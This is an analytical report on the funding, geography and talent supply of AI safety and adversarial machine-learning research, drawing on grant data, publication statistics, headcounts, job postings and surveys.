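GARD and the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning enlarged an existing field. Researchers had been publishing attacks on spam filters since 2004, and DARPA described adversarial AI as "a rapidly proliferating field" with dozens of attacks and defences. How much GARD added to that growth is unknown because the field was already expanding.

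Clear cases of money starting a topic are harder to find. Even the founding donation for cooperative AI came after a written agenda and a workshop. AI Forge may be such a case, because DARPA chose its challenges partly on the grounds that companies neglect problems without immediate commercial uses. Control, which hardly appears in the tracker, fits that description well, but interpretability, the tracker's largest topic, fits it badly, at least as a general subject.

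The safe-learning programme explicitly aimed to create "a community of researchers" who would both design safe systems and reason rigorously about their safety. Its first awards totalled $10.9 million for 11 projects, according to NSF. Six of the projects concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines, and two concerned generative AI. The call for proposals also covered work on interpreting the internal logic of learned models, but none of the 11 project summaries mentions it. Most of the money seems to have gone to people in robotics, control engineering and formal verification who were already close to the subject. NSF may have received more adventurous proposals and rejected them, so the awards alone can't show what applicants were willing to do.

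NSF could use its own files to compare what applicants who narrowly won grants and those who narrowly lost were working on five years later. The two groups' proposals should be similar in quality, so if the losing applicants had gone into AI safety just as often, the grants had mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway.

### The cost of changing direction

The best causal evidence on redirecting researchers comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds topics that scientists choose themselves, but sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and requests applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to work on something new.

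Myers measured how similar each NIH request was to each scientist's earlier work and checked who applied. Scientists were more likely to apply when NIH offered more money, but similarity mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile. Myers also accounted for competition, since a larger sum attracts more applicants and makes each one less likely to win.

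In the abstract of a 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimates that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers left both numbers out of the published abstract, which mentions only a "substantial amount of funding", so they are best treated as rough.

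If quadrupling the funds means adding $1 million, the starting amount was about $330,000 a year. The safe-learning programme offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and $1.5 million over four years for larger ones. That is about $267,000 and $375,000 a year, close to the starting amount in Myers's draft. By this estimate, NSF should have expected to attract people who were already working on something similar, and its first awards appear to have gone largely to such people.

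The comparison is loose, because changing direction probably costs more in a medical laboratory, which may need new equipment, animals and trained staff. A computer scientist can often start on a new problem with the same skills and a different model. Researchers in machine-learning security moved from image classifiers to language models within a few years, and the new models probably attracted them more than any grant did. NIH also did not choose its topics at random, so Myers's estimate depends on how well the statistical model accounts for everything else that made a request attractive.

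Targeted funding can be worthwhile despite high switching costs. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The estimates are for scientists with an established body of work. Students who have not yet specialised have less to give up by changing direction, which is one reason AI safety funders also pay for training programmes.

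### Depending on one funder or employer

When one organisation provides most of the philanthropic money, its opinion about which problems matter can determine what researchers study. If it loses interest in a topic, the people working on it may have nowhere else to apply. Researchers may also avoid criticising the funder's views, or describe their work in terms they expect it to like. Acknowledgements can't show whether any of this has happened, because a researcher who changed a proposal to please a funder is unlikely to say so in the paper.

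Smaller research topics are more vulnerable to losing a grantmaker. Interpretability, with researchers at many universities and companies, would survive the loss of any one, but control might not. Relying on employers carries the same risk, because a company can close a team, keep its results private or move its staff to more profitable work.

The argument for concentrated funding is that neglected work has no other funder. A panel that must agree on every grant is likely to prefer subjects its members already know, whereas a single donor can back an unpopular idea within weeks. The tracker's data are consistent with this. About a third of safety papers up to 2025 had a recorded link to organisations or funders on its list, and most of the later growth came from people with no such link. Early money may have made the subject respectable enough for others to join. But language models also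 became much more capable and widely used in those years, which gave outsiders their own reasons to study safety.

Machine-learning security grew without a known founding donor, but it had an advantage over some safety topics in that spammers were already attacking filters. Concentrated funding is easiest to defend for problems that have not yet hurt anyone who could pay for a solution. Once public agencies and companies are willing to fund a topic, there is much less reason to let one donor shape it.

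Funders can also give money without keeping control of it. In the safe-learning programme, NSF reviewed the proposals and barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. No investigator could have more than two awards. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a smaller funder, Manifund, a platform where several people make grants independently and in public.

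However, having many contributors does not guarantee independence. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and the project studies how to control the kind of system OpenAI sells. AI Forge will include companies in the forum that funds and manages its university projects. These companies can offer models and computing power that few universities could afford, but they will also have a say in which weaknesses of their products other people study.

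## Which countries and institutions hold the expertise

China publishes more than the United States on adversarial machine learning. ETO found that 27% of articles from 2019 to 2024 had authors at Chinese organisations, and 18% had authors at American organisations. The United States leads in AI safety, which ETO defines broadly, with 30% of articles from 2018 to 2023 compared with China's 12%.

The safety figures come from an older release. For 2019 to 2024, ETO again puts China at 12% but the United States at only 21%, probably because ETO corrected its affiliation data between releases. The contrast between the two subfields remains, but American output on safety is about 1.75 times China's in the newer data, down from 2.5 times.

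The affiliation data still has gaps, and they seem to be larger for safety. According to ETO, 28% of the distinct organisations in its database have no country. The shares of the ten leading countries add up to 77% in adversarial machine learning but only 57% in safety, so at least 43% of safety articles have no recorded author in any of those ten countries. Some must come from smaller countries, but many are probably preprints that entered the database without their authors' affiliations. *Project Results From COMET* (Price, 2026) describes a possible remedy. The COMET team trained a small language model to extract affiliations from preprints and has produced the first open affiliation data for everything on arXiv up to December 2025.

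Both sets of figures cover only English-language articles, which probably understates China's share. They also count authors by where they worked rather than where they trained, so a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing who takes a job at Stanford counts towards the United States from then on.

### Articles, citations and growth

China's lead in adversarial machine learning depends on what one counts. Multiplying each country's articles by its average citations gives a different order.

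| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Citations per article | Total citations | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as a share of its articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 25.9 | 233,000 | 1,084 | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 263,000 | 854 | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 11.7 | 45,000 | 181 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 35.0 | 49,000 | 218 | 16% |
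| Australia | 1,013 | 89% | 39.8 | 40,000 | 201 | 20% |
| Singapore | 641 | 119% | 44.9 | 29,000 | 139 | 22% |

The United States has 13% more total citations than China, and Britain has more than India despite publishing little more than a third as many articles. But China's annual output doubled over the period while America's fell, so the American articles are older on average and have had more time to collect citations, an advantage unrelated to quality.

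ETO's list of highly cited articles avoids this problem because it takes the top tenth from each publication year. China has 32% of the articles on that list and the United States has 26%. China has also overtaken the United States in AI as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, reported that the United States had 36% of highly cited articles and China had 31%. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's figures are 33% for China and 24% for the United States, though the corrected affiliations make the size of the change uncertain.

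The American advantage in citations comes almost entirely from the most cited papers. The 854 highly cited American articles average 226 citations each, compared with 129 for the highly cited Chinese articles. The remaining articles average about 13 citations for the United States and 12 for China. Total citations are therefore a reasonable guide to whose work shaped the field's methods. I expect the number of articles to be a better guide to who could test a model for weaknesses, since a competent tester need not have written a famous paper.

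The Australian defence think tank ASPI (2023) also ranked countries by the most-cited tenth of papers, using work from 2018 to 2022. Together, Australia, Britain and the United States (AUKUS) led in a category covering adversarial AI and reverse engineering. ETO's newer figures don't settle whether the AUKUS countries are ahead of China. Their highly cited articles add up to 1,273, but a paper with authors in two of the countries counts twice. If more than 189 are repeats, China alone is ahead.

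The order of countries is also changing quickly, which six-year totals don't show. Assuming each country's output changed at a steady rate, China and the United States each published roughly 1,000 articles on adversarial machine learning in 2019. In 2024, China published about 2,100, India 1,200 and the United States 960. India's articles seldom reach the highly cited list, and their newness can't explain this, because the list compares articles from the same year.

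The same calculation gives a rise in American safety articles from about 1,500 to 2,500, and in Chinese ones from about 460 to 2,100. Real growth was surely less even, and ETO's data for 2024 may be incomplete, but the American lead in safety was probably much smaller by the end of the period than the six-year totals suggest. The highly cited list includes 13.5% of Chinese safety articles and 13.9% of American ones.

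The American decline in adversarial machine learning is harder to interpret, since American output on AI as a whole grew by 35%. ETO assigns articles to subfields within AI by comparing their text with Wikipedia articles on each subject. If it did so here, a paper on jailbreaking a chatbot might match less well than one on fooling an image classifier, and researchers who switched from image classifiers to chatbots would seem to have left the field. The method could also wrongly count work on generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other to produce realistic images and need not involve an attacker. Nvidia, whose researchers are known for such image generators, averages 239 citations on its 32 articles, more than any other company in ETO's top ten. This is consistent with ETO having counted work on image generators, but one famous paper on attacks could have the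 same effect.

### What each country specialises in

A country that publishes a quarter of all AI research will publish a lot on almost any topic within AI. The specialisation ratio corrects for this:

specialisation ratio = country's share of the subfield / country's share of all AI research.

A ratio above 1 means that the country has a larger share of the subfield's articles than of AI articles overall. Both shares have to come from the same data release. For the United States, dividing the old safety share of 30% by the new AI share of 14% would give 2.1, while using the new safety share gives 1.5. The ratios below use ETO's article counts for 2019 to 2024 and the totals they imply, which are about 1.84 million articles on AI, 56,000 on safety and 33,000 on adversarial machine learning.

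| Country | Share of all AI | Share of AI safety | Share of adversarial machine learning | Ratio, safety | Ratio, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% | 21% | 18% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| China | 25% | 12% | 27% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| India | 10% | 4% | 12% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 4% | 4% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 4% | 5% | 3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Canada | 2% | 3% | 3% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
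| Japan | 3% | 2% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

China's lead in adversarial machine learning mostly reflects the size of its AI research. Relative to total AI research, the United States specialises in the subject slightly more than China does. China's 0.5 in safety is the unusual figure. About 4.5% of American AI articles concern safety, compared with 1.5% of Chinese ones. This threefold difference would remain even if ETO had missed many safety articles, as long as it missed them at the same rate in both countries.

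ETO counts research on bias as safety research, which may explain part of the gap between the United States and China. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 papers on AI bias with American authors and 60 with Chinese authors. The Chinese papers concentrated on technical topics and generative AI, and China contributed 1.5% of the work on general fairness. The gap would probably be smaller without bias research, but ETO does not publish a safety count that excludes it.

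Adversarial machine learning grew out of cybersecurity as well as AI. ETO credits China with 18% of all cybersecurity articles, India with 17% and the United States with 14%. Dividing each country's share of adversarial machine learning articles by its share of cybersecurity articles, rather than AI articles, raises China's ratio to 1.5, leaves America's at 1.3 and lowers India's to 0.7. China's share of the subfield is much closer to its share of AI than to its share of cybersecurity, which suggests that its researchers came to the subject mainly from machine learning.

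India's security researchers seem to apply AI to security more often than they study attacks on AI. ETO ranks India first in research on AI for cyber defence, such as detecting intrusions, with 23% of articles, and China second with 15%. These researchers have relevant training, but a count of articles on adversarial machine learning would miss most of them.

### Universities and companies

Nine of the ten institutions with the most articles on adversarial machine learning are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545 and Tsinghua University with 384. The tenth is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The United States has more than 6,000 articles but no institution in the top ten, so its expertise must be spread across many institutions. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, in third place, belongs to the academy in first place, so the ten are not all independent,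 and articles by researchers who list both count toward both totals.

Carnegie Mellon University leads in AI safety with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Google was in the top three in the previous release and is now seventh with 363, though its articles still average about 200 citations, four times the American average. ETO doesn't group "Google Research" and "Google Cloud" under one parent, which can affect a company's rank.

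Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's ranking. Baidu is tenth with 76 articles, and Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is also on the list with 93. Bosch makes car parts, and ETO's definition of safety includes research on whether a vision system works reliably in traffic. The ranking would therefore be little help in finding experts on misaligned language models.

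The conference tracker uses a narrower definition, so its results are closer to what people in AI safety would expect. It produces two lists, which credit joint work differently. Suppose a MATS fellow leads a paper with a mentor at Anthropic and a student at Mila. If the tracker counts every affiliation, Anthropic and Mila each get a paper. If it picks one main organisation, the paper goes to MATS, even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgements.

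MATS is the main organisation on 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind leads with 107 papers, followed by OpenAI and Anthropic. A company is the main organisation only when its own authors lead the paper, which is the case for fewer than half of Google DeepMind's papers. Company researchers evidently do much of their published safety work as coauthors and mentors on projects that others lead.

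The first ranking also favours Mila, because the tracker's creators deliberately let the language model be lenient when it assigned papers to non-corporate organisations. They acknowledge that it credited Mila with some papers that Mila members had only coauthored or mentored, and that it did not do this for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a lead of 46 to 42 is not meaningful. MATS ranks first with 48 papers, which show where people learned to do the research. Its fellows stay for months, and many of them now work at other organisations.

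Both rankings leave out most of the field, because only about a quarter of the safety papers are linked to anyone on the tracker's list. The list is not meant to cover ordinary university departments.

### San Francisco, London and other cities

Many of the best-known organisations are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and MATS is in Berkeley. Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute are in London. Headquarters are a poor guide to where authors work, because Google DeepMind also has researchers in California and Anthropic has an office in London. A paper that gives only the company's name could come from either place.

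The field looks more scattered in ETO's broader data. Stanford, Berkeley and Google together have at most 1,220 safety articles, about a tenth of the American total. The largest producer, Carnegie Mellon, is in Pittsburgh, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is near Boston, and Georgia Tech is in Atlanta. The Technical University of Munich is the only European institution in the top ten, so London has none. The two hubs matter most for dedicated safety organisations and the companies that build the most capable models, but much of the research on robustness, explanation and bias happens elsewhere.

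### What proximity adds and costs

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used the patents of 109,846 inventors to study whether inventors achieve more when they work near others in the same field. The ten largest computer science clusters held 69% of American inventors in that field. Inventors who moved to a larger cluster produced more patents, and Moretti concluded that the cluster itself made them more productive. He estimated that doubling the size of a cluster raises an inventor's output by about 5% (an elasticity of 0.0676).

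That conclusion now looks doubtful. Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, a comment on the paper, found errors in both tests of causation. The first followed inventors who moved, to rule out the possibility that promising people choose large clusters. It didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving, and a corrected version found no effect. The second used growth in other cities to predict the size of each cluster, but the data was not sorted by city, so the code subtracted one city's figures from another's. The corrected estimate was not statistically significant.

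Wiebe notes that these null results could miss a real effect of clusters because of errors in recording who moved. But Wiebe also found that patents from larger clusters were cited less. In one set of estimates, doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent, which would cancel the gain in the number of patents. This may be because large firms in large clusters file weak patents for use in lawsuits, a practice that would matter little in AI safety, where few researchers patent anything.

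According to *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe's account of the work, Coefficient Giving, AI safety's largest philanthropic funder, commissioned the replication because Moretti's paper was the main evidence on technology clusters behind its funding of housing policy. Any funder that pays researchers to move to San Francisco to make them more productive should be equally careful with that evidence.

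Other research still supports some benefit from being near skilled people. In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) used differences in state taxes to separate the effect of top inventors' arrival from other local changes, because taxes can attract an inventor to a state without directly changing how good its other inventors are. They found a causal effect on the productivity of inventors already there.

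Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied how sharing an office affected software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024. They compared teams that had shared an office with teams that were already spread out, before and after the office closures of 2020 and the later orders to return. Sitting near teammates increased feedback on code by 18.3% and improved its quality. Younger and newer engineers gained most, while experienced engineers wrote less code, presumably because they were helping the others.

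AI safety has many newcomers and relatively few experienced supervisors, so this trade-off is probably sharper than at an established company. An office full of fellows could learn quickly from one senior researcher but leave that person little time for research. The study covers desks and teams, so it cannot show whether two organisations benefit from being in the same city.

Having institutions in one city makes it easier to change employers without moving, and people with several past affiliations may help connect institutions. But a community that relies on conversation among people who already know one another can be harder for outsiders to see, as mechanistic interpretability was for many language researchers in its early years.

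### Expertise that publications miss

Publication counts probably understate expertise at companies more than at universities, where careers depend on papers. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* suggests that Google and Microsoft may withhold security research for security or competitive reasons, or publish it on their own websites, which ETO's database does not cover. A company that finds a way past its own model's safeguards has the same reasons to withhold the finding.

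Classified work is even harder to locate, because a government laboratory that tests models for military use may publish nothing and its staff may not be free to describe their jobs. Job postings that require both machine-learning skills and a security clearance would give some indication of demand, but not of how many people already do the work.

Even complete publication data would measure effort better than ability. The 2026 update from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) ranks China first for highly cited research in 69 of 74 technologies, including natural language processing, where China recently overtook a narrow United States lead. ASPI says the ranking is a sign of a country's future technological level but does not measure its current one.

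Chinese-language papers are the gap that outsiders could most easily fill. ETO once had better coverage of Chinese journals but, like many organisations outside China, has lost access to them. To match the American total for safety, China would need about 5,000 articles that ETO has not counted, or roughly three for every four it has counted. That is possible, but it would not necessarily change China's low specialisation ratio, because the missing journals also contain other AI research. The ratio would rise only if Chinese researchers were more likely to write in Chinese when their subject was safety than when it was AI in general. They might be, for topics close to domestic regulation. Labelling a random sample of AI articles from Chinese journals with ETO's own definition of safety would be enough to find out.

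## Which skills and people are in short supply

Records of where experts work do not show whether there are enough of them. People in AI safety often speak of a talent bottleneck, but the phrase can describe at least four shortages, each with its own remedy. There may be too few people who can do the work at all. There may be plenty of specialists in security and in machine learning, but too few people who know both subjects. There may be too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, or too few managers to run teams. Or capable people may be available, but nobody has the money to employ them.

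### How to tell the shortages apart

Each shortage should leave different traces in hiring.

| Shortage | Applicants | Vacancies | Pay and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Few capable applicants at any level | Slow to fill at every level | Pay rises across the field |
| Too few with two skills | Many with one skill, few with both | Slow to fill only where a post needs both | The combination earns more than either skill alone |
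| Too few mentors or managers | Many capable juniors for each place | Junior posts fill fast, senior posts slowly | Mentors already supervise as many people as they can |
| Too few funded posts | Many capable applicants at every level | Few, and quickly filled | Pay stays flat and mentors have time to spare |

The number of applicants per place is the easiest of these measures to find and to misread. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for 14 PhD fellowships, or about 17 per place. Places were scarce if most of the applicants could have done good research, but if only 20 could have, the foundation took most of the capable applicants. To find out which, someone would have to assess the rejected applications or follow what those applicants did next.

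A rejected applicant cannot tell whether an organisation lacked mentors or money. The difference appears when the organisation receives funding for another junior post. It can hire within weeks if money was all it lacked, but if it has nobody to supervise the new person, it will leave the post empty or look for someone senior instead.

### Counting the people

A public headcount from September 2025 put AI safety at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), up from about 400 in 2022. An FTE is one person's full-time work, or part-time work adding up to it. About 600 did technical research, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. For broad policy institutes, the compiler also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety.

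The technical list has 70 entries and a stated total of 645 FTEs, including 25 at three groups marked as closed in 2024. Apart Research appears twice, with the same founding year and category but 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The rows add up to 649, so the stated total must include both. Without the duplicate, the active technical workforce would be about 610 or 580 instead of 620, depending on which row is wrong. Either is close enough to the rounded figure of 600.

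A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley made a more serious objection, saying that the list counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety full time without using the label. It also listed 10 technical FTEs at the researcher's own centre, when 18 would have been closer. The compiler agreed and described the count as a proxy for the size of the field. It excludes, for example, someone who splits their time between ordinary language-model benchmarks and new alignment methods.

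There is also some overcounting. A member of a Cambridge institute listed with 25 FTEs thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But the critic expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, and the conference tracker supports this, since about three quarters of its safety papers have no recorded link to any organisation or funder on its list.

The number of people counted as working on AI security depends heavily on how they are labelled. The headcount gives each organisation one category, and the five organisations under "AI security" have 21 FTEs between them. It puts all 50 technical FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute under evaluations and all 40 at Anthropic under interpretability, so any security specialists there are counted in those categories instead. ETO's data, however, imply about 33,000 articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. Even if every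 article had a single author and each author wrote ten, that would be 3,300 people. Most of them probably work in university departments that the headcount did not try to cover.

Abbey Chaver, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, instead counted people in AI infrastructure security by project. This field protects models and the computers they run on from human attackers and from AI systems that act without permission. Chaver listed organisations, estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects, and arrived at about 120 people, or 40 to 60 full-time equivalents (FTEs). That is two to three times the 21 FTEs in the headcount's security category, even though Chaver left out work that depends heavily on machine-learning research.

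The ranges for the separate problems add up to between 88 and 150 contributors, so the figure of 120 is roughly their midpoint. The conversion to FTEs is less certain because it implies that the average contributor spends between a third and a half of their time on this work, and Chaver gives no evidence for that share. Chaver also calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and probably missed independent and unpublished work. The estimate is still enough to show that the subfield has dozens of FTEs rather than thousands.

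Security workers in general are not in such short supply. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) estimates that there are 4.97 million worldwide, including IT staff with significant security duties. If one in 10,000 of them moved into AI infrastructure security, that field would gain about 500 people. But Chaver is looking for a much smaller group, mainly mid-career engineers who have protected AI companies, very large cloud services or national-security systems. Experts in machine-learning hardware and people who can write technical standards are also scarce.

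Training more of those engineers would not create organisations to employ them, so some would have few places to work. According to Chaver, policy institutes can take on more people, but outside the AI companies there is often no organisation to turn an institute's proposal into working technology.

### Employers who want both skills

Job advertisements give a wider view of the demand for people who know both AI and security. Martinez and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied these advertisements in *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity* (2020). Their data came from Burning Glass Technologies, which collected postings from more than 45,000 websites.

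A posting counted as an AI job if it mentioned at least one skill in artificial intelligence, machine learning, data science or natural language processing. A cybersecurity job had to mention a skill from one of seven groups, such as network security, firewall software or information security. The analysis excluded five career areas that produced many false matches, including healthcare, where privacy rules often require training in information security.

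In 2019, about 34,000 US job postings listed both AI and cybersecurity skills. These made up 10% of AI postings and 5% of cybersecurity postings. Martinez and Musser report growth of about 2,700% since 2010, which implies a starting point of roughly 1,200 postings, not the "few hundred" they mention. Most of that growth came from a 14-fold rise in AI postings overall, since the share of them listing security skills only doubled, from about 5% to 10%. The share of cybersecurity postings listing AI skills rose nearly eightfold, but from less than 1%.

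The jobs looked more like AI jobs with some security added than security jobs with some AI added. Of the ten most common titles, seven were among the ten most common AI titles and three were among the ten most common security titles. Banks and insurers were the second-largest source of demand, after professional and technical services.

The study is limited as evidence about AI security because its search terms cannot separate a bank that wants a fraud detector from a company that wants someone to attack its models before release. Martinez and Musser were mainly interested in AI as a tool for cyber defence. Burning Glass also had no data on whether anyone filled the posts, so the study shows that demand for the combination was growing, but not that employers struggled to find it.

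Newer data show much more demand. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), produced with a consortium of technology companies, covers the G7 economies.

| Source | Area | Period | Cybersecurity postings asking for AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and Musser | US | 2019 | about 5% |
| CompTIA | US | May 2024 to April 2025 | about 10% |
| Cisco | G7 | October 2024 to March 2025 | 14.2% |
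| Cisco | G7 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 28.5% |

The rows do not form a single series. CompTIA's period includes Cisco's first period, but their figures differ by four percentage points, presumably because they cover different countries and define AI skills differently. The doubling within Cisco's data is better evidence of growth because the method stayed the same.

Much of this demand is still for people who can use AI. Among cybersecurity postings that mention AI agents, 55% list Python automation, 42% list knowledge of how to secure models, and 27% list AI red-teaming.

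Higher pay suggests, but does not prove, a shortage of people with both cybersecurity and AI skills. In the United States, the median advertised salary in cybersecurity postings that require AI skills is 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity postings. Some of this premium could be ordinary pay for experience, if postings for senior staff mention AI more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (2026) reports from the same research that senior postings grew by 65% while junior ones grew by 5.9%. Comparing postings with the same title and required experience would show how much of the premium is for AI skills.

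Surveys disagree about whether employers lack people or skills. *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) found understaffing at 47% in AI and 40% in cybersecurity. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS Institute, 2026) asked 947 managers and recruiters to choose between "not enough staff" and "not having the right staff", and 60% chose the second. SANS Institute sells security training, so it benefits if employers conclude that their teams need courses. Respondents also had to choose one answer, though their organisations may well have had both problems.

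### Supervisors and managers

SANS Institute's figures on hiring are harder to dismiss as marketing, and they are consistent with a shortage of senior people. Senior hires took six months or longer in 55% of cases. Only 4% of respondents found entry-level posts the hardest to fill, compared with 27% for posts requiring at least 15 years of experience.

AI safety seems to have the same problem. In late 2025 MATS Research, part of the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Even well-funded organisations could not take on many juniors without supervision getting worse, so they hired people who needed almost no supervision. This finding is more credible because it is inconvenient for MATS, which trains junior researchers. But MATS Research only summarises impressions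 and gives no figures for how many people each mentor supervises or how long vacancies stay open.

An invented example shows how supervision can limit the field's growth. Suppose each mentor can supervise four juniors for three years, and one of the four then becomes a mentor. The number of mentors doubles every three years, or grows by about 26% a year. If half of the new mentors take jobs where they supervise nobody, growth falls to about 14% a year, however many people apply to join.

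Some of the larger organisations had enough mentors to take on more people but could not get approval for the posts.

Current vacancies also lean towards experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open posts at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title.

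Counting vacancies on a single day overstates the share of posts that are slow to fill. If organisations advertise equal numbers of junior and senior posts over a year, but fill junior ones in one month and senior ones in six, there will be about six senior vacancies for each junior one on any given day. The snapshot is consistent with a shortage of senior people, but it does not show that organisations rarely hire juniors. Some organisations may also recruit juniors through fellowships without advertising a post.

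Management may be the easiest of these gaps to fill from outside the field. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), research managers are hard to find partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. A good manager needs some familiarity with the research but doesn't have to be a great researcher. Experienced project managers and executive coaches could do the job, and they far outnumber senior alignment researchers.

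### Missing knowledge and missing incentives

A company may lack defences against adversarial machine learning because its staff do not know how to build them or have no reason to. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, who described both problems. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

| Barrier | What practitioners described | Would training them help? |
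|---|---|---|
| No exposure | University and online courses rarely covered attacks on models | Yes |
| Misunderstanding the attacker | One thought that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems, although outsiders could query its model | Yes |
| Research that is hard to use | One estimated that a tenth of practitioners could read the academic papers | Partly |
| No ready-made tools | Nobody knew of a defence they could simply import | No, someone has to build the tools |
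| No clear responsibility | Several assumed that the security team, web developers or the company's owner would deal with it | No |
| Time and money | One put the cost of the necessary specialists at millions of dollars a year | No |
| Lower accuracy | One said that a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy, because it would lose money | No |

Practitioners lacked some of this knowledge because they had little incentive to acquire it. They mostly learned what a project, a client or a degree required, and almost none of these required knowledge of machine-learning security. The exception was a data scientist who worked for a defence intelligence agency, saw attacks regularly, and was the only one to report having colleagues who specialised in machine-learning security. This person also gave the estimate of millions of dollars a year, so the defences were still unaffordable even where the attacks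 were well known.

Training could still change some incentives if it reached the people who set them. Another practitioner thought customers would accept lower accuracy if they believed an attack could ruin the project. A course for managers and clients might therefore achieve more than another course for engineers.

Mink and colleagues recruited freelancers through an online marketplace, and all were 23 to 37 years old. The interviews show that these barriers exist but not how common each is. More senior people at large companies might have described clearer responsibilities and bigger budgets.

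The 2026 survey by Kakkad and colleagues supports the point about accuracy. About two thirds of the 12 professionals surveyed expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. Respondents rated money as less important than ethics or convenience when deciding whether to adopt defences. This seems to contradict the earlier interviews, but they may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that money mattered more to them than ethics, and they may not have controlled a budget. Some recommended hiring security experts, and many wanted technical training for machine-learning engineers. The survey did not test whether the greater concern among people with a security background led to better defences.

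### What AI agents change

AI agents could reduce some of these shortages and make others worse. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

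Leading 26% of the work does not mean replacing 26% of the staff. Let s be the share of the work that agents lead, and c the time people need to direct and check that work, as a fraction of the time they would need to do it themselves. The human time required, compared with having no agents, is

1 − s + s × c.

If s is 0.26 and c is 0.2, people need about 79% of the time they needed before. An employer could cut its research staff by about a fifth or get about 26% more research from the same people. If checking takes as long as doing the work, c is 1 and agents save no time. Demand for researchers therefore depends on how long the work takes to check and on whether employers want more research or lower costs.

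So far, agents seem to replace execution more than planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject. This suggests that expertise becomes more valuable when agents are available, although experts may also choose tasks that suit an agent better.

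The people MATS Research interviewed had noticed a similar difference. Senior engineers recognised and corrected badly designed code from an agent, while junior engineers often accepted it and built programs that someone later had to rewrite. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for people with good research judgement to rise. AI safety already has plenty of people for junior technical work and too few with good research judgement, so agents will worsen this imbalance if the interviewees are right.

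That forecast may underestimate the agents. Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude did at least as well as the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of research judgement, which MATS Research's interviewees found the hardest skill to develop. The result may overstate Claude's judgement, because people are more likely to choose badly at difficult points than in routine work. Even so, employers cannot assume that agents will only carry out the work while people decide what to do next.

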